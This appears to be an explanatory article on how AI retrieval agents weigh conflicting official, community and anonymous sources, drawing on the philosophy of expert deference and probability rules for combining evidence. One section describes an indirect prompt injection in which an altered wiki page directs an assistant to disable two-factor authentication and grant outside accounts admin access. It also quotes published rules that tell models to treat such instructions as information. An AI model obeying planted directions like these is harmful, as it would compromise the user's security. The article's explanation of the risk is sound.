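# How AI agents rank their sources by authority, and when they should defer to them

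## Retrieval agents, conflicting sources and two kinds of authority

A retrieval agent is an AI system that looks up documents or calls software tools, then uses what it finds to answer a question or take an action. It is built on a large language model, a program that has learned to continue text by training on an enormous amount of it. The model's knowledge from training has gaps and goes out of date, so developers connect the model to a search engine or a store of documents. The sources it retrieves often contradict each other. For example, a government page might give one figure, a forum thread might give another, and an unsigned post might dispute both.

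Agents settle such contradictions partly by considering which source makes each claim. An authority ranking is any ordering, learned or written down, by which an agent prefers some sources to others before it judges the particular claim. People rank sources too, and can hardly avoid it. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) start from a point they credit to the philosopher John Hardwig: nobody has the time or capacity to master every subject, so everybody depends on the testimony of others. Someone who asks an agent a question also depends on the agent to select the testimony that reaches her.

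Suppose she asks whether the latest update to a program on her work computer is safe to install. The program's maker says on its page that it has tested the update and that the update is safe. Several users on a forum report that they installed it and lost files.

### One query, step by step

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces a retrieval agent to three actions: search, fetch and stop. At step $t$ the agent chooses its next action based on its history $h_t = (q, o_{1:t}, a_{1:t-1})$, which consists of the question, everything it has observed so far and every action it has taken. A search returns the top $k$ results, each with a title, a web address and a short extract. A fetch returns the text of one page. After stopping, the agent writes its answer. Because the history includes all earlier observations, what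 the agent reads first can affect what it looks for next.

The agent first decides whether to search at all. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Web search tool*, the company's model Claude searches when a request depends on recent or changing information and answers directly when established facts are enough. This decision is already a choice between sources, because the model's own memory is one of them. The choice is easy for a new software update, which is probably more recent than the training data.

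The wording of the query also affects which sources come up. A search for the update's release notes will tend to bring up the maker, while adding "data loss" to the update's name will tend to bring up the forum. Developers can also state a preference in the prompt. OpenAI's equivalent guide, *Web search*, includes a sample prompt that tells the model to prioritize reliable, current sources, such as peer-reviewed research, health organizations, regulators and drug companies' earnings reports.

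The search engine next ranks the pages by its own criteria. How much this ranking matters depends on the product. In the simplest mode that Microsoft's *Web search* describes, the model passes the user's question straight to the search tool and bases its answer on the top-ranked sources, so the engine's ranking largely determines which sources the answer uses. In the agentic mode, the model manages the search itself. Developers can also filter the sources. OpenAI lets them limit a search to as many as 100 domains, or block as many as 100. Its sample code for a question about a diabetes drug allows the World Health Organization, two US health agencies and two medical databases, and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. A similar filter would exclude the forum in the update case, so the agent would never learn of the users' reports, even though nobody had judged them false.

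The agent then opens some of the remaining pages or relies on their snippets, which are a poor basis for settling a disagreement. In *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a search for "When did Toyota first come?" returned snippets with the dates 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that the dates belonged to different events in the company's history and didn't conflict. Agents still skip the full articles fairly often. Yu and colleagues ran MiroThinker-30B and GPT-5-mini on 100 hard browsing tasks and had GPT-5 classify the errors. It found undue reliance on snippets in 17 MiroThinker runs and 20 GPT-5-mini runs. On another set of 100 tasks, GPT-5-mini stopped before it had enough evidence 75 times, and MiroThinker did so once. An agent that stops at the first satisfactory page is in effect ranking sources by the order in which it opens them.

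Some systems add another filter at this point. In newer versions of Anthropic's tool, the model can write and run a small program that removes irrelevant search results to save space in its context window, the text it can read at one time. But deciding what is relevant takes judgment, and a program that kept only passages about "compatibility" would discard a user's story about vanished photographs.

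OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, explains that the system appends a tool's output to the conversation as a new message with the role "tool", then runs the model again. The model therefore receives the developer's instructions, the user's question, the maker's page and the forum thread as one continuous text, with labels marking which part is which.

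Several preferences can act at once when an agent weighs conflicting sources. Some come from training. In tests reported in *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026), models tended to favor governments and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Agents can also favor evidence that they meet early or repeatedly, as they did on DeepHalluBench, a benchmark cited in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026). Yu and colleagues found a closely related error, in which the agent overlooks a contradiction or leans on an early or prominent source, in 10 of 100 research reports from one agent framework and 23 of 100 from another. The two frameworks ran on different models, so the difference could come from the framework or the model.

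Agents can also favor a source because it states an answer directly. *DRNOISE* (2026) kept the task, the truthful records and the search interface fixed and added one plausible document that directly stated a conflicting answer. Agents did not consistently check the records when that answer was available. In the update case, the maker's page gives the direct answer, while the forum thread is more like a set of records that the agent has to work through. Designers can require the agent to do that work. *VeriTrace* (2026) presents a research agent that scores the quality of its sources and notes where they disagree, though the paper acknowledges that early search results can still bias the agent.

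Finally, the agent acts or gives an answer with citations. It usually cites only some of the sources it consulted. OpenAI returns the full list of consulted URLs in a separate field, and it is often longer than the list of cited ones. A user who reads "safe to install" above a link to the maker's page cannot tell whether the agent missed the forum thread or read it and discounted it. Researchers also have limited ways to check how agents use sources. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that no current benchmark covers the whole chain from a claim to its citation, to the passage in the source, to the reliability of the source.

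### Official, community and anonymous sources

An official source is a body, such as a government agency, a court or a product's maker, speaking in its institutional role. If one of the maker's engineers posts on the forum in her own time that the update worries her, her post is not an official statement, even though she may know more than whoever wrote the company's page.

A community source, such as a forum or wiki, is a place where many contributors, identifiable or pseudonymous, post and correct each other. An anonymous source is a text whose author and track record nobody can establish, such as a polished web page with no named author and no history. Pseudonymous contributors differ from anonymous sources because they can have a track record that an agent could in principle examine, such as ten years of forum posts under an invented name.

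These labels describe who is speaking, not how reliable the speaker is. Reliability is the probability that a source is right on a given kind of question, and agents and people tend to forget that it depends on the kind of question. The maker of a program is almost always right about the version number of its own update. When the question is whether the update destroys files, the maker has better test data than anyone else, but it also has a smaller range of machines than its customers have between them and a commercial interest in the answer.

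Reliability also differs from credibility, the term used in much of the research. Schuster and colleagues, following the psychology of communication, treat source credibility as an audience's attitude toward the originator of a message. This attitude may rest on general assumptions about a type of source ("presumed" credibility) or on what third parties report about the source ("reputed" credibility). Reliability is a property of the source itself. An authority ranking helps an agent find the truth only to the extent that credibility matches reliability.

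Ranking sources need not lead to deference, either. Epistemic deference means believing a claim because a source asserts it, instead of assessing the evidence oneself. An agent defers if it reads the maker's assurance and concludes that the update is safe because the maker would know. It could instead give the maker's assurance more weight than the forum posts and still consider what the users describe.

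### What it means for sources to conflict

A knowledge conflict is a contradiction between retrieved documents ("inter-context" conflict) or between a document and what the model learned in training ("context-memory" conflict). Researchers usually use this classification, which *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) credits to a 2024 survey by Xu and colleagues. The survey also includes "intra-memory" conflict, where a model answers the same question differently when the wording changes, without any outside source involved. Context can include more than retrieved web pages. For example, *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) treats a conflict between an agent's stored memories and its stored procedures as a special case of inter-context conflict.

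This classification shows where a contradiction occurs but not why. Cattan and colleagues, at Google Research, sort conflicts by cause, arguing that each cause calls for a different response. They collected 458 queries and ran most of them through Google Search for the top ten results. Trained annotators then decided whether the results disagreed and why. They found no conflict in 161 cases. The rest fall into the following kinds, each illustrated with a version of the update case.

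| Kind of conflict | Queries | Response that Cattan and colleagues recommend | The update case, if it were of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary information | 115 | Combine the partial answers, without presenting a debate | The update is safe on most machines and erases files on one model of disk |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 115 | Report the disagreement neutrally | The maker and the users differ over how much risk counts as "safe" |
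| Outdated information | 62 | Prefer the most recent information | The maker fixed the fault after the users wrote their posts |
| Misinformation | 5 | Disregard the inaccurate source | Someone invented the reports, or the maker's assurance is false |

Cattan and colleagues count all 297 of these as conflicts, but by their own definition complementary answers are compatible with each other. Real contradictions make up 182 of the 458, or about 40 percent. These proportions don't carry over to the web at large, because the queries came from collections that were likely to produce disagreement. The misinformation count is probably tiny partly because search engines push low-quality pages out of the top ten. An agent that reads further down the list, or searches a company's own document store, does not have that protection.

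The table shows that an authority ranking has only a narrow use. Ranking the maker above the forum helps directly only in the last row, and only if the maker is the one telling the truth. If the reports are out of date, the agent needs the dates. If they come from owners of one model of disk, both sources are right, and an agent that picks the maker will give those owners a wrong answer.

### Authority to inform and authority to instruct

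So far, "authority" has meant a source's standing as evidence for what is true, which is its authority to inform. In agent design, the word can also mean authority to instruct, which is a party's right to tell the agent what to do.

A tax agency's page, for example, is about the best evidence there is of the filing deadline, so an agent has good reason to believe it. But if the page also contains an instruction to email last year's return to a certain address, an agent that came for the deadline should not send the email, because the agency is not its user and the user only asked for a date. Conversely, the user has every right to direct the agent but may be wrong about when her taxes are due.

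AI companies have written fairly detailed rules for the second kind of authority. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI ranks instructions from "root" rules that nobody can override, through system, developer and user instructions, down to guidelines. Below these is a category called "No Authority", which contains tool outputs and any quoted text. Every web page that an agent retrieves belongs there, whether it comes from the tax agency or an anonymous poster. "No Authority" means that the page has no right to command the agent, but the page may still be excellent evidence. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the ranking as a way to decide which instructions apply when they conflict, so it doesn't help an agent decide whether the maker or the forum is right about the update.

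*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of the character and conduct it wants from Claude, covers both kinds of authority in a single passage. Claude should weigh evidence by the reliability of its source. It may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there are clear signs of a fault, and should be skeptical of content from unreliable websites. But it should treat instructions inside any document or search result as information rather than commands, however reliable the source is. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not follow them directly, but should take into account that the email contains them when it decides how to help the user.

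The two kinds of authority are harder to separate when a user delegates her authority to instruct. OpenAI gives the example of an employee who asks the assistant to follow the security procedures on the company's internal wiki. An attacker has altered the page to include directions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. OpenAI wants the assistant to stop and ask the employee whether she means this. She delegated her authority to a page she believed was the IT department's, and the strange directions are evidence that it no longer is. Attacks that hide commands in material an agent will read are called indirect prompt injection.

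In the update case, the maker's page might include the words "Install now", and a forum user might tell readers to run a certain command to recover their files. To the agent, these are evidence of what the maker recommends and what one user thinks will recover lost files, not orders. The woman asked only whether the update was safe, so an agent that installed it would exceed her request. If she had asked the agent to install the update provided it was safe, its belief about the update's safety would determine whether it did so. A false assurance on a trusted page could then lead to the loss of her files, even if the page contained no instructions.

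## When deferring to a source is rational, and for which claims

Neither the woman nor her agent has tested the update, so both must rely on someone else's word. Philosophers have debated since the 1980s how a layperson should treat an expert's word. They mostly had patients, pupils and jurors in mind, but their arguments also apply to a retrieval agent, as long as we account for the things an agent can do that a patient can't.

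### Why laypeople depend on experts

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) asks how beliefs that people take from others can be rational, such as his own belief that smoking causes lung cancer, for which he doesn't have the evidence himself. He proposes that a layperson can rationally believe a claim when they have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. The layperson's reasons show that the expert has carried out the necessary inquiry, but they don't strengthen the case for the claim itself.

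Hardwig thinks someone can rationally believe an expert's claim even if she has not done the inquiry behind it, could not do it, and cannot assess or even understand its results. He also holds that a layperson cannot rationally refuse to defer to someone she acknowledges as an expert. In his view, a patient should not read up on his illness and then diagnose himself. The patient can ask other doctors about his doctor, but then he relies on them.

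A retrieval agent depends on other people more for their observations than for their reasoning. It can read the specialist literature faster than any human layperson, and a strong model will understand most of it, so it is less often unable to follow an expert's reasons. But it hasn't investigated the subject itself. For example, it hasn't installed an update on ten thousand machines, and it usually has no way to do so. It therefore needs to know who was in a position to observe what.

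### Preemption and total evidence

Hardwig's layperson defers, but it is unclear what should happen to the reasons she already had. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz had answered a similar question about the authority to give instructions. He argued that a legitimate authority's directive replaces a person's own reasons for and against the act. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light without weighing the law against her hurry. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) restates the theory of her 2012 book, which applies Raz's account to belief. When an authority believes a claim, that fact preempts a person's other reasons bearing on the claim, meaning that it replaces them rather than adding to them. Zagzebski considers this preemption justified when a person conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority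 than by working the matter out herself. In a second version of the condition, the person judges that a belief taken from the authority is more likely to survive her later reflection than one she works out herself.

Under preemption, someone who defers to an expert on a question still has her own reasons, but she may not use them to answer it. The rival position, total evidence, is that the expert's word is one more piece of evidence, often a very strong one, which she should weigh together with everything else she knows.

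The main argument for preemption is about track records. Suppose an authority answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. A less reliable layperson gives its answers extra weight but still overrules it on ten questions. If she is right on three of those and the authority on seven, she finishes with 86 correct answers instead of the 90 she would have had by always deferring. Raz argues that she errs as rarely as the authority where she follows it, but at her own higher rate where she overrules it. Zagzebski adds an experiment in which a green light flashes 75 percent of the time and a red one the rest. Rats bet on green every time and are right 75 percent of the time. People bet on green in about 75 percent of trials and are right only 62.5 percent of the time if the order is random.

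Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, argues against both the argument and its conclusion. The layperson's score depends on which ten answers she overrules. If she overrules the authority only when she has strong evidence of a mistake, she might be right on seven of the ten and finish with 94. Lackey's own examples of such policies are to follow the authority except when one knows it is wrong, or except when what it says is highly doubtful. Also, a person who always followed the authority because its word outweighed her own reasons would get the same score as one who set those reasons aside, so the track record cannot favor preemption over giving the authority's word very heavy weight.

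Lackey's more famous objection concerns outrageous errors. Zagzebski had imagined a physician who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. She argued that the physician loses her authority because the patient trusts his belief that he shouldn't take so many pills more than he trusts his judgment that the physician is a good guide. Lackey asks how the patient could notice the error. He can recognize the advice as absurd only because of what he already knows about pills, and preemption requires him to set that knowledge aside. If he may use it to decide whether the physician is still an authority, he is still weighing evidence.

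Two more of Lackey's points apply especially to agents. First, when two recognized authorities contradict each other, preemption gives no way to choose between them, because picking the better supported one would require weighing evidence, which preemption rules out. Second, someone who has relied on an authority alone has had no reason to collect other evidence, so if she later loses faith in that authority, she has nothing to fall back on. An agent that read the maker's page but never opened the forum thread would be in that position, and it could not recover by thinking harder.

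*Epistemic Authority*, by Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann, revises preemption to meet these objections by explaining it as a familiar kind of defeat. Suppose a man sees widgets that look red and then learns that a red lamp is shining on them. His impression of redness no longer counts as evidence of their color, however vivid it is, though he has gained no evidence that they are some other color. Philosophers call such information an undercutting defeater. On this account, an authority's belief is also an undercutting defeater. It gives the layperson reason to think that somebody better qualified has already evaluated her evidence, so if she adds that evidence again she will count it twice or misjudge it.

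Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, agrees with Lackey that Zagzebski's reply fails, because a reason with no weight cannot overturn the authority that removed its weight. But he argues that an expert's word removes only the layperson's reasons within the expert's domain. The layperson keeps her knowledge of what other experts think, her logic and her knowledge of other disciplines. The patient prescribed 4,000 pills can therefore reject the prescription, because he would have heard if anybody took so many pills and can infer that his physician is in a small minority. Grundmann tries this approach on eight outrageous statements. It gives grounds to reject six, and he accepts that it gives none for the other two. A patient in a community cut off from all other medical opinion would have no reason to reject the 4,000 pills, although he might need a second opinion before acting on such a dangerous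 instruction.

He also argues that outrage at an expert's claim is a poor guide to whether the claim is wrong. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens a losing door from the other two, and the contestant may then switch. Most people refuse to switch, although switching raises the chance of winning from one third to two thirds. A layperson who overruled mathematicians whenever they seemed obviously wrong would lose this game more often.

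Grundmann attaches three conditions to preemption, and they matter more for agents than the dispute about pills. The layperson must have no reason to think that she holds relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert's judgment rests on something outside the field, or that the same evidence would support several equally rational answers. In the update case, all three conditions are in doubt. The users wrote about their lost files after the maker had finished its tests. The maker's assurance may reflect commercial and legal concerns as well as engineering. And two careful people could disagree about whether the same failure rate is safe. So even a convinced preemptionist would not tell the agent to disregard the forum thread.

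Critics doubt that experts meet the first condition as often as Grundmann supposes. In a handbook chapter also called *Epistemic Authority*, Jäger (2022) retells a story from the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated a route and an altitude for a long flight. His instructor called the plan nonsense, named a different route and a lower altitude, gave no reason and took off. Nothing in the story shows that the instructor knew what the calculations had taken into account. In another case, an astronomer says a comet will be visible, but a layperson looks up on a clear night and cannot see it. Constantin and Grundmann say the question is now outside the astronomer's domain, because the layperson's eyes are as good as hers. Jäger objects that by the same reasoning the astronomer would lose her authority if the layperson did see the comet, which is odd.

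Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* defends a narrower version of preemption. *The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism* attacks the narrower versions, arguing that some of them can't explain how a layperson could rationally keep disagreeing with an authority. For retrieval agents, weighing the total evidence looks like the better default. An agent can seldom establish that an official source has considered everything the agent has found, and if it wrongly assumes so, it will discard the evidence that would have exposed an error. But Constantin and Grundmann's warning about double counting still applies. An agent that reads the maker's test report and then the maker's conclusion from that report has one body of evidence, so it shouldn't treat its own amateur reading of the figures as a second opinion.

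### Choosing between rival experts

The principle of total evidence requires an agent to weigh its sources but doesn't specify how. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers the hardest case, in which two putative experts contradict each other and the listener is a novice with no opinion of her own that she trusts. He compares her to a juror who did not see the crime but can find out whether each of two eyewitnesses was there and how good their eyesight is. In another of Goldman's examples, a man resting in a parked car with his eyes closed has some reason to believe a nearby speaker's descriptions of the passing traffic, until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded.

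Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use. A retrieval agent can look for all of them, with uneven success.

| Kind of evidence | What an agent can check | What limits the check |
|---|---|---|
| The arguments each expert gives | Whether each side answers the other's points, and whether its citations support it | Anyone can now produce fluent argument cheaply |
| Agreement from other experts | How many agree, and whether they cite or copy one another | Shared origins are often invisible |
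| Appraisals by third parties, including credentials | Professional registers, accreditation, court findings | The appraiser's own reliability is a further question |
| Interests and biases | Ownership, funding, what the source sells | Payments may be secret, and an interested party may still be right |
| Track record | Earlier claims against later events | Many claims never get a clear test |

A novice who cannot judge an argument's premises can still notice that one expert keeps answering objections while the other ignores them, and Goldman allows her to treat this as a sign of expertise. Lackey similarly recommends judging experts partly as advisors, by how clearly they explain and how openly they respond to concerns. These tests are sensible for a hospital consultant but weak for a web page, whose author can use a language model to write clear explanations and patient replies. An agent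 can assess an argument better by following its citations and checking any available data than by judging how well it reads.

Counting the sources that agree on a claim can overstate its support. Goldman argues that if a guru's followers would believe whatever he told them, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his word. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that relying on the number of people who agree is often a bad idea but denies that Goldman's principle holds in general. Either way, ten news sites that rewrote one press release did not investigate the story ten times, and an agent can often detect this from matching phrases and dates. Experts may also agree for reasons other than the evidence. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* describes experts who accept a joint position for practical purposes while keeping their objections, provided that their colleagues have given them a fair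 hearing.

Track records are the most promising of the five, because a novice can sometimes check them without any expertise. She cannot calculate the date of an eclipse, but she can check a prediction by looking up on the day. In the update case, the agent could go through the maker's earlier assurances about updates and see how many of those updates it later withdrew. The difficulty is finding outcomes that someone other than the source recorded. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* describes this problem in systems that filter misinformation. The designers need to know which claims are false to tell whether the system works, but without independent access to the facts they can only rely on the system's own output. An agent that scored each source by its agreement with official pages would have the same problem, because official pages would score well whether or not they were accurate.

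*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) doubts that a novice who follows Goldman's method will reliably end up with a better justified judgment. That seems too pessimistic for many of the questions people ask agents. People without expertise can observe whether an update erases files, though they can't settle most disputes between, say, rival economists that way. When rival experts disagree about how to interpret data that the agent cannot see, the agent should probably report the disagreement and leave it open.

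### Three kinds of claim

Some of an official source's claims are true because the source decided them, unlike the expert judgments discussed so far, which might be mistaken. If a city charges $40 for a parking permit, its decision makes $40 the fee, and a hundred forum posts listing it as $35 cannot outweigh that. The same goes for a deadline set by the body entitled to set it, or the date on which a software maker will stop supporting an old version.

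The agent can still go wrong here by relying on a page that is old, contains a misprint, or comes from a body that doesn't decide the matter. A tax agency is a very reliable source for a deadline set by the legislature, but it decides the deadline only when it has the power to set or extend it. So the agent should check whether the body decides the question and whether the page gives its current decision. Community sources can help with both checks. A resident's post that she paid $45 last week doesn't change the fee, but it is a reason to look for a newer page.

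Other claims are true or false whatever the source says, but the source has privileged access to the facts. An agency knows how many applications it received. The maker knows how many machines have reported a crash and which tests its engineers ran. Jäger calls the simplest form of this a positional advantage. For example, someone phoning from another part of the world knows whether the sun is shining there without being a meteorologist. Deference is usually reasonable because nobody else has the records. The agent has to worry less about error than about the source's candor. A source can leave out the awkward part of its files, and outsiders will have trouble noticing unless a court, an auditor or an employee reveals it.

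Individuals, as well as institutions, can have privileged access. Grundmann discusses a physician who examines a brain scan and tells a patient in terrible pain that he has no pain. Even on the preemption view, the patient can reject this, because he has a way of knowing about his pain that the physician lacks. Likewise, the forum user is the best available source on whether her photographs are still on her disk, and the maker has no grounds to correct her from a distance. She has no such advantage in knowing what removed them, since she may have deleted them herself, or the disk may have failed on the same afternoon.

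Finally, a source merely reports on some matters, such as the safety of a drug or the faults of its own product, and can't make a claim about them true by stating it. The maker's assurance that the update is safe is one such claim. It may rest on excellent private data, but an agent should still weigh it like any other expert opinion, considering the speaker's interests and track record.

Because of these differences, no single ranking of sources works for every claim. The maker must rank above the forum's users on the end of support for the old version, but below them on whether files have vanished from their disks. Separate rankings for subjects such as medicine and software wouldn't solve the problem, since both questions concern the same program. Grundmann builds this point into his definition of an expert as someone who is more reliable than somebody else in a domain when using a particular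 method. An astronomer predicts a comet's return far better than a layperson but sees it in the night sky no better. For each claim, an agent needs to rank the ways in which the different sources came to know it.

Whether a source's identity should matter also depends on the kind of claim. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, argues that identity is legitimate evidence when an AI system has to take somebody's word, but that the strength of an argument the system can inspect is a separate question. Current models don't keep the two separate. In a preregistered test, Loi gave several models the same policy arguments attributed to different sources. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol rated a national-security argument about AI policy at 0.359 out of 1 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an antiwar group, and at 0.639 when it was attributed to College Republicans. For a civil-rights argument, the ratings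 were almost equal, at 0.742 and 0.721 respectively. The models were therefore not just adding a fixed bonus for a preferred group. Loi considers it plausible that the ratings depend on how well an argument fits the positions the model associates with the group, though the test did not isolate this effect.

Loi does not conclude that models should ignore who is speaking. A source that speaks against its apparent interest may deserve extra belief, because it loses something by doing so. If the maker announces that its update destroys files, that is much better evidence than an announcement that the update is safe. The agent should still be somewhat cautious, since admitting a small fault is a well-known way to seem honest about large ones.

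### What crowds and unnamed sources contribute

If official sources deserve no general priority on claims they merely report, how much to trust the alternatives is an empirical question. In theory, a crowd can be more reliable than an expert. Grundmann imagines an expert in mental arithmetic who is right 90 percent of the time and 1,000 laypeople who are each right slightly more than half the time. If the laypeople all work independently and reach the same result, their agreement outweighs the expert's contrary answer. Forum users seldom work independently, because they read the thread before they post. How much weight their agreement then deserves depends on the mathematics of combining sources.

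Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested whether ordinary people can rank sources. In *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality* (2019), they asked two online samples of 1,010 and 970 Americans to rate their trust in 60 news sites, a mix of mainstream outlets, highly partisan sites and sites that publish invented stories. Democrats and Republicans disagreed a good deal, mainly because Republicans trusted the mainstream outlets less, but both groups trusted those outlets far more than the other sites. When the researchers gave the two parties equal weight, the crowd's ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers.

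The crowd did this without any research, but much of its skill came from familiarity. When Pennycook and Rand dropped the ratings of participants who didn't know a site, the crowd became much worse at telling good sites from bad ones. People distrust sites they have never heard of, and most sites that invent stories are obscure. An agent that borrowed the crowd's ranking would mark down a small, careful publication along with the frauds.

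Jennifer Allen, Antonio Arechar and colleagues (2021) studied individual stories rather than sites in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*. Three professional fact-checkers researched each of 207 articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking, and 1,128 laypeople rated the accuracy of the headlines and opening sentences. The average rating from a politically balanced group of about a dozen laypeople agreed with the fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with one another.

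Community Notes, the system on the social network X, depends on people who correct posts and rate one another's corrections. It does not count votes. As Stefan Wojcik and colleagues (2022) explain in *Birdwatch*, named after the system's original title, a model predicts the rating that user $u$ will give note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the average rating, $i_u$ is how generously the user rates notes in general, and $f_u \cdot f_n$ measures how well the note suits the user's viewpoint. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's appeal regardless of viewpoint. The system publishes a note only if $i_n$ is high enough, so a note that pleases one political camp and annoys the other will not appear, however many supporters it has.

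Published Community Notes have done well on at least one technical subject. Matthew Allen, Nimit Desai and colleagues sampled 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged 97.5 percent of them entirely accurate (*Characteristics of X (Formerly Twitter) Community Notes Addressing COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation*, 2024). About half cited highly credible sources, such as government agencies and peer-reviewed studies, and only 7 percent cited sources of low credibility. The accuracy figure covers only published notes and does not measure how many false posts never received one.

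Community notes are also hard to compare with the authorities because the notes cite them. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein et al., 2025) used language models to classify the sources in a large collection of notes and found that note writers cited professional fact-checkers up to five times as often as earlier research had reported. The crowd is accurate partly because its members find the right official or professional page and apply it to a particular post. An agent that finds a community note and the agency page it cites should not count them as two independent sources.

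An official source can also depend on users to learn about product faults. Microsoft released an update to Windows 10 on October 2, 2018, and stopped distributing it within days, after users reported that it had deleted their files. Peter Bright reported in *Microsoft's problem isn't how often it updates Windows* (2018) that volunteer testers had already told the company about such losses before the release. Microsoft's John Cable confirmed the fault in a company post of October 9, *Updated version of Windows 10 October 2018 Update released to Windows Insiders*. It affected people who had redirected a standard folder, such as Documents, to a new location and left files in the old one. According to Cable, users had reported actual data loss in 0.01% of installations.

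In the first days of October, an agent that trusted only Microsoft would have told people with redirected folders that the update was safe. An agent that trusted only the complaints could have concluded that the update was wrecking computers everywhere, when about one installation in 10,000 had led to a report of lost files. The users knew that their files were gone, but Microsoft had the installation counts and source code needed to estimate the rate and find the cause.

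An anonymous source has no track record to judge, but can still point to evidence that others can check. In March 2014, according to John Carreyrou's *Theranos Whistleblower Shook the Company* (2016), Tyler Shultz, an employee of the blood-testing company Theranos, wrote to New York State's public health laboratory under an invented name. He described how the company handled its proficiency tests, the quality checks that regulators require. An official replied that the practices he described would amount to cheating and would break state and federal rules. She could judge that without knowing who he was, and regulators could inspect the laboratory to find out whether his description was true instead of taking his word for it. Two years later Theranos voided all the results from its Edison testing devices for 2014 and 2015.

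## Combining sources of unequal reliability

An agent that weighs all its evidence needs a rule for how much each source should count, and probability theory supplies one for yes-or-no claims. The rule is easiest to state in odds. Odds of 3 to 1 mean a claim is three times as likely to be true as false, a probability of 0.75.

### The odds formula

Let $r$ be a source's reliability on the kind of question at hand. The agent starts from its prior odds, the odds it would give the claim before reading the sources. It multiplies them by $r/(1-r)$ for each source in favor and divides them by $r/(1-r)$ for each source against. The result is the posterior odds:

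$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{\prod_{i \text{ for}} \; r_i/(1-r_i)}{\prod_{j \text{ against}} \; r_j/(1-r_j)}$$

In the update case, suppose, with invented numbers, that the maker's page has a reliability of 0.95, each forum post has a reliability of 0.7, and the prior odds are even. The page alone gives odds of 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1, that the update is safe. One post alone gives odds of 2.3 to 1 that it is unsafe, three independent posts give 12.7 to 1, and four give 29.6 to 1.

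| Maker's reliability | Posts reporting lost files | Odds that the update is safe | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | None | 19 to 1 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | One, or several copies of one | 8.1 to 1 | 0.89 |
| 0.95 | Three independent | 1.5 to 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | Four independent | 0.64 to 1 | 0.39 |
| 0.6 | One | 0.64 to 1 | 0.39 |

The maker outranks each user in the first four rows but still loses in the fourth. An authority ranking gives only the order of the sources, and the agent also needs to know how much they differ in reliability.

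In the last row, the maker is right only 60 percent of the time on this kind of question, so its page contributes odds of 1.5 to 1 and a single post outweighs it. An agent that used the maker's general score of 0.95 here would overstate the page's evidence by a factor of almost 13, an error as large as ignoring three independent posts.

The formula assumes that the sources are independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, learning that one source is mistaken doesn't change the probability that another is. It also assumes that the agent knows how reliable each source is, and that each source is equally reliable whether the claim is true or false. The maker could easily fail this last condition. Suppose that 95 of every 100 updates are safe and the maker calls all of them safe. It is right 95 percent of the time, but its assurance is worthless as evidence, because it would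 have said the same about a bad update. A statement's weight is the probability that the source would make it if it were true, divided by the probability that the source would make it if it were false. This equals $r/(1-r)$ only when the source is equally likely to err whether the claim is true or false.

People who lose files after an update are much more likely to post about it than people who don't, so a forum with a million readers will probably contain three complaints about any update. The agent should estimate how much more likely three complaints are after a bad update than after a good one.

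The prior matters too. If 19 of every 20 updates are harmless, the prior odds are 19 to 1, and the probability that the update is safe is about 0.97 even with three posts against the page. But an agent that also used this fact to estimate the maker's reliability would be counting it twice.

For questions with more than two possible answers, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, derive a rule that assumes one true answer and $n$ equally likely false ones. Each source with accuracy $A$ contributes a factor of $nA/(1-A)$ to the answer it gives. They assume more than one false answer, but setting $n = 1$ turns their rule into the odds formula with even prior odds.

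Agreement is much stronger evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose the maker admits on its page that the update empties one of eleven folders and names one, while three independent users all name another. The odds narrowly favored the page on the yes-or-no question, but they now favor the users by 67 to 1, because people who were mistaken would usually name different folders. That figure is too high if many people make the same mistake, such as repeating an answer that used to be correct.

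### Copies

If the three posts all repeat one original, together they contribute 2.3 to 1, and the probability that the update is safe is 0.89 instead of 0.60. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma et al.) mentions two false reports that spread this way, a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a second bankruptcy of United Airlines. Language models can also give repeated claims extra weight, which makes it more important to discount the copies before the model reads them.

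Often the agent only suspects copying. Dong and colleagues give each additional source a fraction of a vote, equal to the estimated probability that it reached its answer independently. In their example, three sources agree, each pair has a 40 percent chance of being linked by copying, and a copier copies 80 percent of its answers. The first source gets a full vote, the second gets 0.68 and the third 0.46, for a total of 2.14. If the same copying probabilities applied to the forum posts, they would contribute about 6.1 to 1 instead of 12.7 to 1, and the probability of safety would be 0.76.

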